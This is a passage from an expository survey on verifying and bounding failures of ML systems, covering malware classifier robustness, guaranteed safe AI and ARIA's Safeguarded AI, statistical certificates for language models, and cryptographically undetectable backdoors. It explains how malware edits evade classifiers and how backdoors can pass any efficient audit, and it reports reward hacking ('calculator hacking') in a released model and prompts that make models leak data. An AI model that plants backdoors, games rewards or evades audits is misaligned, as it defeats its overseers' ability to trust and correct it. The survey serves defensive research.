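Here $x \leq x'$ means that every feature is at least as large in $x'$ as in $x$. Local robustness can also be written in one line. Cordeiro and colleagues call it a geometric property because it depends on distances between lists of numbers, not on what the numbers represent. This is convenient for researchers, who can apply the same formula to photographs, sentences and malware.

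Writing domain-specific properties requires knowledge of the task. ACAS Xu's engineers specified, for example, that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They could write this rule because each of the network's five inputs is a physical measurement.

An engineer can still make mistakes when translating the formula for the verifier. Most verifiers read specifications in the VNN-LIB language, in which the one-line robustness property becomes a couple of thousand lines for a small image. A VNN-LIB file can only describe violating inputs to search for, so the engineer has to negate her property by hand, and if she gets a sign wrong, she may receive a valid proof of the wrong statement. Cordeiro and colleagues also point out that VNN-LIB has no formally defined meaning, which makes it hard to check that a file expresses what its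 author intended.

### Properties that resist formalisation

"Flags all malware" has no such formula, and neither does even "works on the files it will receive in use". Researchers call the inputs a network receives in normal operation its data manifold, and Cordeiro and colleagues write that in most cases it has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples. The theorem then doesn't cover files unlike any in the vendor's collection, and new malware is often unlike them.

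The mail agent's requirements are even harder to specify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper on proofs of AI safety, considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts outside the conversation. If the mail agent tells a customer to pay into a new bank account, the message is harmless if the account belongs to the company but harmful if it belongs to a thief. A specification that covers only the agent's inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two cases.

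One could require instead that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

Engineers often fall back on a proxy, a measurable condition that usually accompanies the one they want. The agent's owners might require that no reply contain an account number that isn't on an approved list. A short program can enforce that, but a thief can get around it with a link to a page that displays the number. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even a proxy that tracks human judgement well in normal situations can stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the proxy. They also see difficulties with learning the specification from human choices, since several sets of preferences can usually explain the same choices, however much data there is.

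In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues suggest reinterpreting robustness for generative models as a requirement that similar inputs produce similar content. The difficulty then lies in defining "similar", because two replies that differ only by the word "not" are close as strings but opposite in meaning.

### Robustness against a malware author

Robustness is the property classifier vendors are most likely to offer, so it matters whether it reflects what a real attacker would do. Grese and Pasareanu distinguish several versions in *Verification of the learned model*. Sensitivity concerns changes to a single feature, such as file size. Targeted robustness rules out one particular wrong answer. This suits the gateway, because a malware author wants his file to pass as harmless and gains nothing from having a harmless file flagged as malware. Grese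 and Pasareanu acknowledge that all of these guarantees cover only small regions around individual points.

For malware, a small region may contain no other real files. Suppose the classifier has 4,000 features, each set to 1 if the file has some trait, such as a call to a particular system function, and 0 if it doesn't. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the perturbation set contains every list of numbers within 0.1 of the original in each position, but only the original list can come from a real file. Verifying the whole set may take a lot of computation, yet the vendor learns no more about real files than by running the classifier once.

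Cordeiro and colleagues call the underlying mismatch the "embedding gap". A program deals with things like files and yes-or-no answers, while the network receives real numbers, most of which don't correspond to any such thing. A verifier may therefore report a counterexample that no malware author can use, such as one in which a trait is 0.37 present.

A malware author's actual constraint is that the file must still run and do its damage. He can append junk, add calls that the program never uses, compile the code differently, or encrypt most of it so that it unpacks itself on launch. These edits can change hundreds of features from one extreme to the other. If $e$ is the code that computes the features and $m$ is the malicious file, the set that matters to the gateway is

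$$D^{*} = \{\, e(m') : m' \text{ runs and does what } m \text{ does} \,\}$$

Nobody can compute $D^{*}$ exactly, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way. But the vendor can choose a class of edits and enclose all their effects in a set that a verifier accepts.

Additions are the easiest class to verify. Suppose a program's author can switch on any of 1,000 features by adding material that the program never uses. That gives $2^{1000}$ combinations, or about $10^{301}$. A verifier can cover them all by letting each of those features range from its present value up to 1 while the others stay fixed. This range also includes fractional values that no real program has, so the proof may fail unnecessarily, but if it succeeds, it covers every combination of additions.

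The vendor can also build the protection into the classifier. In a network of weighted sums and ReLUs without negative weights, raising an input can never lower any later value, so the network is monotone and no addition to a file can reduce its score. But the classifier then can't lower a score for anything a file contains, even a valid signature from a well-known publisher, so it will probably block more harmless mail. The guarantee also doesn't cover removals. An author who encrypts his code hides the suspicious calls, which changes those inputs from one to zero and can lower the score.

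To extend such a result to the gateway, Cordeiro and colleagues would split the argument into three lemmas. The first is that the network has its property on the chosen set of numbers. The second is that this makes the classifier, together with its feature code, behave correctly on files, which here requires every permitted edit to keep the features inside the set. The third is that the surrounding program then blocks what it should. Neural network verifiers address only the first. Cordeiro and colleagues knew of one language, Vehicle, that supports the second.

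### Attempts at more realistic sets

For images, researchers can describe a change by what it does to the scene instead of by how far each pixel moves. These are called semantic perturbations. Let $T(x, \theta)$ be the image $x$ rotated by an angle $\theta$. The set is then

$$D = \{\, T(x, \theta) : -10^{\circ} \leq \theta \leq 10^{\circ} \,\}$$

A rotation of 10 degrees can turn a pixel at the edge of a black letter from black to white, so most of these images lie far outside a box that lets each pixel change by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The set has only one free parameter, the angle, and a verifier can treat the transformation $T$ as an extra layer in front of the network. But the set covers only the changes someone thought to include, so a proof about rotation does not show that the network will correctly classify a traffic sign with a sticker on it.

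Grese and Pasareanu describe DeepSafe, a method that derives larger regions from the data. It groups training examples that lie close together and share a label, then verifies the largest region it can around the centre of each group. They suggest checking inputs against these regions during operation and lowering the confidence assigned to any input that falls outside all of them. This could help the gateway recognise unfamiliar files, although a malware author may be able to edit a file until it falls inside a region of harmless ones.

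Some changes, such as fog or a different camera, are too complicated to write as a formula. For these, researchers can train a generative model $g$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image, and verify the classifier on everything $g$ produces for $z$ in some range. Dolcetti and colleagues mention a project that uses a generative network this way, to turn system states into plausible input images. The result holds only for images that $g$ can produce. If its training data contained no snow, those images probably contain none either. Nobody has a specification against which to verify $g$ itself.

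A similar approach can be applied to text using embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts sentences. The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses a box around the embeddings of one sentence's variants, which is meant to correspond to a meaning.

The box is a poor match for the set of possible paraphrases. The benchmark's embeddings have 30 numbers each, so a box has $2^{30}$ corners, about a billion. A few dozen variants can be near only a tiny fraction of them, and most of the box may correspond to no sentence. Some of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found may therefore be points that no user could reach by typing. The box can also miss a paraphrase that nobody generated. It is worse if the box contains a sentence with a different meaning, because a successful proof would then show that the classifier gets that sentence wrong.

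### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious answer to the specification problem is to model the world as well as the network, so that engineers can write specifications about outcomes. For the advice about the bank account, the model would have to include who owns the account. Dalrymple and colleagues call a family of such proposals "guaranteed safe AI". Each has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model.

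Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each part. A world model can range from a trained black-box simulator to a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people want. In one of their more modest examples, an AI system translates a program from one language to another. The specification is that both programs behave alike and the new one lacks certain kinds of security hole, and the world model is little more than a list of permitted inputs and a threat model.

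In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim that this approach is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their plan largely avoids verifying neural networks, which they consider too messy. Instead, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and turn them into ordinary code, with a proof that the code is safe. Secure hardware would run only code that comes with such a proof.

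The best argument for formal verification is that a proof doesn't depend on trust in whoever produced it. No AI system, however intelligent or hostile, can prove a false theorem, and checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for general mathematics that is only 300 lines long. An owner could therefore have an untrusted system write both the code and the proof, as long as she controls the specification and the checker. Tests offer no comparable protection, because a system might recognise the test, and an attacker might find an input that the testers missed.

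Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory. To the complaint that the world is too complicated to model, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also include uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ in each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

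$$(1 - \epsilon)^n$$

This is a fair reply, but under the formula a guarantee can weaken quickly as the number of steps grows. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, a proof about 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37% chance that no error occurs. The one-in-a-thousand figure also needs a justification, which a proof cannot provide.

### The objections and the narrower reading

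Doubts about proofs of real-world safety predate these proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued that a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. This seems the lesser worry because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, current theories are extremely reliable in the conditions where computers operate, and a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions.

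Biology is a more serious obstacle. Proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans would require a model of how the resulting virus or protein behaves in a human body, perhaps over years, and nobody has anything close to one. Even with perfect knowledge of the relevant laws, the prover would need data about the body's starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells.

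Critics add that makers of cars and drones would profit enormously from proofs that their products cannot hurt anyone, yet none of them has such a proof. Formal methods help in these industries, but the theorems are about the software or a simplified model of the road. Better automated theorem proving would not solve this, because it does not supply an accurate model of the physical world. A buyer also has to know that her machine matches the one described in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden changes.

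Defenders reply that the critics are attacking a much broader claim than the one in the proposal. Building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make listed pathogens does not require simulating a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues give that example themselves, along with computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area.

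The reply is right about these examples, but the objections apply in full to other goals in the proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro also want AI systems for biochemical design to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, and one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a medical diagnosis agent whose world model describes the human body.

The narrow properties have limits too. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list may accept a slightly altered one, much as a malware classifier may accept an edited file. Its security therefore depends on how its designers define the neighbourhood of each pathogen. The login property still holds when a thief uses a stolen password. Both properties may still be well worth proving, provided the owner knows what they leave out.

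### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The programme began in mid-2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. These guarantees would come from a verified "gatekeeper" that checks what the AI system proposes.

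ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded projects in the theory part of the programme. The teams plan to write a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Nine more teams received funding in spring 2025 to prepare applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

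Dalrymple then cancelled the programme's £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the needed skills anyway. The money went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

Later, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

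ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, so it is not conceding that the critics were right about modelling the physical world. Ammann still lists energy grids, medical devices and clinical trials among possible later applications. But the money has moved towards software and hardware, where specifications are easier to write. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

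A further funding call opened on 4 September 2026. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams must prove security properties under clearly stated threat models and assumptions, and a separate red team will attack each verified system. The red team is a sensible addition, because an attack that succeeds while the theorem still holds reveals something that the specification left out.

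Published results from the applications are modest so far. One team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is now developing products with industrial partners. ARIA doesn't report any deployed system in which a learned component has a quantitative safety guarantee. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

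If the programme's tools succeed, AI systems will produce far more proofs than people can read. Ammann expects that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine closely. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to help reviewers, such as showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

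## Statistical certificates and failure bounds

A verifier must account for every input in a set, which makes large networks hard to verify. Statistical methods instead run the network many times with some randomness and calculate a guarantee from the results. They work on much larger models, but their guarantees hold only with a stated confidence, such as 95% or 99.9%. A 99.9% method gives a false guarantee at most once in a thousand uses on average, provided its assumptions hold.

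### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a second classifier $g$ that comes with a robustness guarantee. To classify an input $x$, $g$ adds random noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \Pr[f(x + \eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently for each number in the input.

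Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move $x$ without changing $g$'s answer. Suppose $f$ gives the right answer on a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. A change $\delta$ to the input shifts the whole cloud of copies by $\delta$, and the answer is safe as long as the share stays above one half. Since the proof assumes nothing else about $f$, it has to allow for the worst classifier consistent with $p$. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, so the cloud moves straight towards it. After the shift, the share of right answers is

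$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations, $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length of $\delta$ (the square root of the sum of its squares). The share exceeds one half whenever $\delta$ is shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and $R$ is about 0.58. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the attacker may change one value by 0.58 or spread a change of the same Euclidean length over many values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so changing each by $t$ gives a length of $t\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55t$. The guarantee covers a change of only about 0.01 in every value, or 2.7 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The harder setting in the certified-training experiments allowed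 8 steps.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so it is estimated by sampling and replaced with a conservative lower bound. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. On ImageNet's full-size photographs, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49%. For a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

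The number of samples also limits the certified radius. If the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same answer, the lower bound on $p$ is $0.001^{1/100000}$, or about 0.99993. The certified radius is then about $3.8\sigma$, even if no change of any size would fool the classifier.

### The loss with dimension

The factor of $\sqrt{3072}$ is the square root of the number of input values, so it is larger for larger inputs. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the same $R$ covers a change of 0.0015 in every value, which is less than half a brightness step.

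Changing the shape of the noise doesn't remove randomized smoothing's weakness on high-dimensional inputs. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that when the noise is independent and identically distributed across an input's $d$ values, the largest change per value that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, extended the negative result to any noise distribution that has to work for every classifier. They showed that protecting against a fixed change in every value requires the variance of the noise on nearly all values to grow in proportion to $d$, so in a large enough image the noise obscures the picture.

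Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images can tolerate more noise before they become unrecognisable, so $\sigma$ can grow with resolution. How much this helps is unclear. Kumar and colleagues say that the ordinary radius $R$ doesn't depend on $d$. The formula for $R$ doesn't contain $d$, but it does contain $p$, which depends on how well the classifier copes with noise on $d$ values, so the formula alone doesn't show whether $R$ shrinks as $d$ grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) states that the upper bound on $R$ also falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Its method splits an image into two smaller ones and smooths each separately, which gives a better bound.

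For a malware classifier with yes-or-no features, a radius of 0.58 covers no edits, because switching a single feature is already a change of length 1. To cover 100 edits, a change of length 10, at $p = 0.99$, the vendor would need $\sigma = 4.3$, more than four times the difference between having a feature and lacking it. Blum and colleagues mention that discrete noise can certify against a limited number of changed features, which suits such a classifier better.

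### The rule of three

A simpler kind of guarantee comes from counting failures. Suppose a component fails on a share $q$ of its inputs. The chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1 - q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ for which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1 - q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a component has no failures in $n$ trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. After 1,000 messages without a failure, the owner of a mail agent can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 0.3% of messages. To claim a rate of at most one in a million, she needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and she needs about 4.7 million trials in total with no second failure.

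The trials must be independent, so a thousand copies of one newsletter provide little more evidence than a single message. The trials must also come from the same distribution as the messages the agent will receive, and a person or an automated check must recognise every failure.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

An attacker breaks the assumption that inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test inputs. Suppose that one ordinary message in ten million makes the agent forward the payroll file. There is about a 74% chance that three million test messages would include none of these, in which case the owner would correctly conclude that fewer than one ordinary message in a million is dangerous. But an attacker who finds the right wording can send it every time. More test messages wouldn't help, because an attack that always works can exist even if only one ordinary message in a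 trillion causes a failure.

Testing on the right distribution is hard even without an attacker. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

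The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test environment and the real one. A confidence interval would not have covered this error, because it accounts only for random sampling error.

The study had a detection threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour. Ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000 clean conversations, by the rule of three. The study also excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' programs and conversations with file attachments, so its results provide little evidence about a company's mail agent.

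### Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates rare failure rates in stages, which takes far fewer trials than random sampling. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst responses, generates variations that do at least as badly, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth and 20% of the final group count as failures, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$. The researchers measured excessively long responses on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They also measured repetitive responses on the ten open-weight models.

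The random prompts come from a mathematical procedure, not from users, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use. The probabilities also change when a different model supplies the vocabulary for the prompts.

Another method keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often random sampling produces a harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sampling from that version and reweighting each response by its probability under the original model. This can estimate a probability of about one in ten thousand with 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would take about 10,000 responses on average to find one such failure.

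Both methods give estimates, not bounds. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful response that the original can produce, the estimate may be much too low, with no sign in the sample that anything is missing.

### Sound bounds for a single prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also fix the prompt, but compute a lower bound on the probability of harm that is certain to be correct. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Anyone with access to these probabilities can search for harmful responses and add up their probabilities. The total is a valid lower bound however many harmful responses the search misses, because finding more could only increase it. Nazeri and colleagues steer the search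 with a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with harm.

For the upper bound they use ordinary sampling with a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact version of the rule of three that also handles observed failures. These are their results for four requests that a model should refuse or answer with care, across several sampling settings:

| Model | Subject of the request | Best certain lower bound | 95% intervals' upper ends |
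|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Dangerous chemistry, with a harmless purpose stated | $3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.25–0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Dangerous chemistry, with a harmful purpose stated | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.04–0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Computer intrusion | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Robbery | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.09–0.12 |

The intervals are extremely wide. For Phi-4, the true probability could be anywhere from about one in thirty trillion to more than one in four. The upper ends are high because each experiment had a budget of only 1,000 tokens. About 12 clean responses would give an upper end of 0.26. The lower bounds prove that harmful responses are possible, but not that they are likely. Some experiments also defined harm by a short list of forbidden terms, so a warning that mentioned one of them would count as harmful.

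The search can still find failures that sampling would miss. In one experiment, it found an unlikely token that was often among the model's ten most probable choices and led to harmful responses whenever the model generated it.

A lower bound on harm can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. The verifier in *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes deterministic lower and upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable response. It explores the most likely responses first and separately adds up the probabilities of the acceptable and unacceptable ones. If the acceptable responses found so far total 60% and the unacceptable ones 25%, the probability of an acceptable response is between 60% and 75%.

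Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on responses of at most 32 tokens. For prompts meant to elicit toxic text, the average bounds on the probability of an acceptable response were 0.68 to 0.91 for Qwen3-4B and 0.03 to 0.32 for Gemma-3-12B. They call a prompt safe if the probability of an acceptable response is at least 90%, so a mail agent that met this standard could still leak the payroll file one time in ten.

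They then sample 300 prompts from a collection that wraps ordinary requests in adversarial instructions. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy collection are risky for each of the five models, meaning that the model reveals a listed email address with a probability above 10%. The true share of risky prompts could exceed the matching upper limits, because unsettled prompts count as not risky. The collection contains only attacks that somebody has already written down.

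Wide bounds are easy to misread. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, *Lumos* (2025) bounds the probability of a safe response between 0.08 and 1 for ordinary input, and between 0.68 and 1 when randomly chosen jailbreaks (texts meant to bypass a model's safety training) are added. The higher lower bound probably doesn't mean the jailbreaks made the model safer. The first interval is wider because the computation settled less of the probability.

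When a second model judges which responses are harmful, its errors matter too. Such judges can be certified, but according to *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), each certificate applies only to a particular response generator and prompt distribution. If either changes, somebody has to label new samples and recompute the certificate.

### Conformal prediction

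Conformal methods use examples with known answers to set a threshold that limits the probability of error on the next example. Suppose the gateway's vendor takes 999 malicious files not used in training, scores them with the classifier and sets the blocking threshold at the tenth-lowest score. The next malicious file then has at most a 1% chance of getting through.

The argument is short. Line up all 1,000 scores, including the new one. If the new file is no different from the others, its score is equally likely to occupy any of the 1,000 places, and it falls below the threshold only in the lowest ten. For $n$ calibration files and the $k$-th lowest score, the bound is

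$$\Pr[\text{the next malicious file gets through}] \leq \frac{k}{n + 1}$$

The bound holds however inaccurate the classifier is, but a poor classifier requires a threshold so low that the gateway blocks a lot of harmless mail.

"No different from the others" means that the 1,000 files must be exchangeable, so that reordering them would not change the probability of the whole sequence. This is slightly weaker than independence. For example, files drawn at random without replacement from one archive are exchangeable but not independent. The bounds by Nazeri and colleagues need no such assumption about prompts, because the prompt is fixed and the only randomness is the model's choice of tokens. But they don't cover the next prompt, which a conformal guarantee is meant to do.

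A conformal guarantee is also an average. A 1% miss rate over all malware could mean that one family making up 1% of the files always goes undetected. With $n$ calibration files, the smallest useful bound is $1/(n+1)$, so a bound of one in a million requires 999,999 files, similar to the number required by the rule of three.

Malware authors deliberately break exchangeability. An author who edits a file until its score falls moves it to the bottom of the 1,000 places, so it is no longer equally likely to occupy each of them.

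### Which randomness an attacker controls

Randomised smoothing holds up better under attack because the defender supplies the noise. Even if the attacker knows the classifier, the method and $\sigma$, the guarantee holds for every change shorter than $R$, as a proof's would. It also applies to networks that verifiers can't handle.

But the running program only approximates $g$, and an attacker can exploit this. The program of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the noisy copies are too evenly divided, and they note that an attacker can make it abstain often with a change slightly smaller than $R$. The gateway must then let the file through or block it. If it blocks every undecided file, an attacker who can alter legitimate mail can stop that mail from arriving. The program also has up to a 0.1% chance of returning a wrong answer each time it runs. If it draws fresh noise for each attempt,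 an attacker who can submit a file 1,000 times has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

Retries also matter for language models. If a fixed prompt produces a harmful response once in a million runs, someone who can repeat it a million times has the same 63% chance of getting at least one. They can also change the prompt, and a bound for the original prompt doesn't cover the new one.

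Tests on random inputs give no protection of this kind. Their advantage over the proofs is that each trial runs the real program, including its rounding errors, as long as the test environment matches the one in use. For accidents, such as sending a file to the wrong Anna, a measured failure rate may be the most useful figure the mail agent's owner can get.

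## Hidden backdoors and evidence of a model's origin

A customer who tests a malware classifier usually assumes that the vendor wants it to work, but a dishonest vendor could build in a backdoor and sell malware authors a way to evade detection. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, no efficient test can reveal such a backdoor. In those cases, the customer has to remove any backdoor without finding it, or get evidence about how the vendor made the model.

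### What makes a backdoor undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, it can get any application approved by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

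In formal terms, the company replaces the agreed training algorithm with one that outputs a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a key. A second algorithm uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that $\tilde{h}$ puts in the opposite class. If the classes are −1 and 1, this means

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \leq \gamma, \qquad \tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

where $\gamma$ limits the size of the change.

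The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell $\tilde{h}$ from $h$, the classifier that honest training would have produced. For every test $A$ that runs in polynomial time, the difference

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1]\bigr|$$

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows. Black-box undetectability allows the test only query access, whereas white-box undetectability also gives it the architecture and all the weights.

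Goldwasser and colleagues prove a black-box result that applies to every training method. It assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions easy to compute but hard to reverse), which most of modern cryptography also assumes. Without the key, even someone who has the backdoored model's weights cannot efficiently find any input on which it differs from the original model. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that a customer who has seen many altered inputs cannot use them to make a new one. But the construction adds a digital signature check to the model without trying to hide it, so an expert who reads the weights might notice the check.

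Their white-box results cover two much narrower classes of model, both networks with one hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random. In the first, random Fourier features, the hidden units compute cosines, and the proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. In the second, the hidden units are ReLUs, and the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph (the planted clique problem).

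In both cases the attacker can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. However, the key is a fixed list of numbers that the attacker adds to the input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can steal the key by subtracting one version from the other.

### Consequences for tests and certificates

If a model's backdoor is computationally undetectable, any efficient audit passes the backdoored model about as often as an honestly trained one. This applies to accuracy tests, searches for odd patterns in the weights, and efficient techniques that nobody has invented yet. Failure bounds from random testing remain correct for random inputs, but they don't cover inputs chosen by the vendor's accomplices.

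Undetectable backdoors also limit robustness certificates. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, and an auditor has a fast procedure that certifies them. If someone finds a white-box undetectable backdoor for that method, the procedure must also certify backdoored classifiers, in which every input has an adversarial example. A sound procedure for such models must therefore either be slow or fail to certify the honestly trained classifiers too.

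The same argument can rule out some backdoors, which gives certified training an advantage. In Kaulen's experiments, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for between 28% and 66% of the test images, depending on the network. If every image had an adversarial example within the perturbation set, a sound verifier would prove none of them robust, and the drop to zero would expose the backdoor. A training method therefore can't have an undetectable backdoor of this kind if a fast verifier can certify its networks this often. This doesn't contradict the black-box theorem, which covers tests that use only a network's outputs, because the verifier also uses the weights. The vendor could still hide a backdoor that uses changes larger than the perturbation set allows.

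### Models trained in the ordinary way

The theorems concern a trainer who plants a backdoor on purpose. An outsider who can only add examples to the training data has much less power than this trainer. The theorems do not show that ordinary training creates undetectable backdoors, or that any model now in use contains one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that poisoned training data cannot install a cryptographic backdoor if the trainer chooses the architecture, settings and random numbers without regard to the attacker's trigger. A cryptographic backdoor needs a rule for recognising the trigger that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. If training on the poisoned examples produces a network that recognises the trigger, then training is itself an efficient way to learn that rule. The argument does not cover poisoned examples that the attacker has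 computed from a secret key and that don't resemble the inputs on which the backdoor is meant to work. It also doesn't mean that poisoned backdoors are easy to find in practice.

A backdoor can be undetectable without being useful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that, for the random Fourier features backdoor, an outsider without the key can efficiently construct stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so a malware author would have no reason to buy the key.

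### Extensions to deep networks and language models

Later research has tried to cover models that people use, but each result has limits. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, allow any training method, provided the trainer then obfuscates the network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code reveals as little as possible about how. A company might do this to protect trade secrets, but the form of obfuscation the proof needs is far too slow for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They extend the method to language models by assuming a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

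Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks, including networks with many trained layers, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The vendor's key is a list $\mathbf{z}$ of changes that almost cancel out in the first layer, so for every input $\mathbf{x}$

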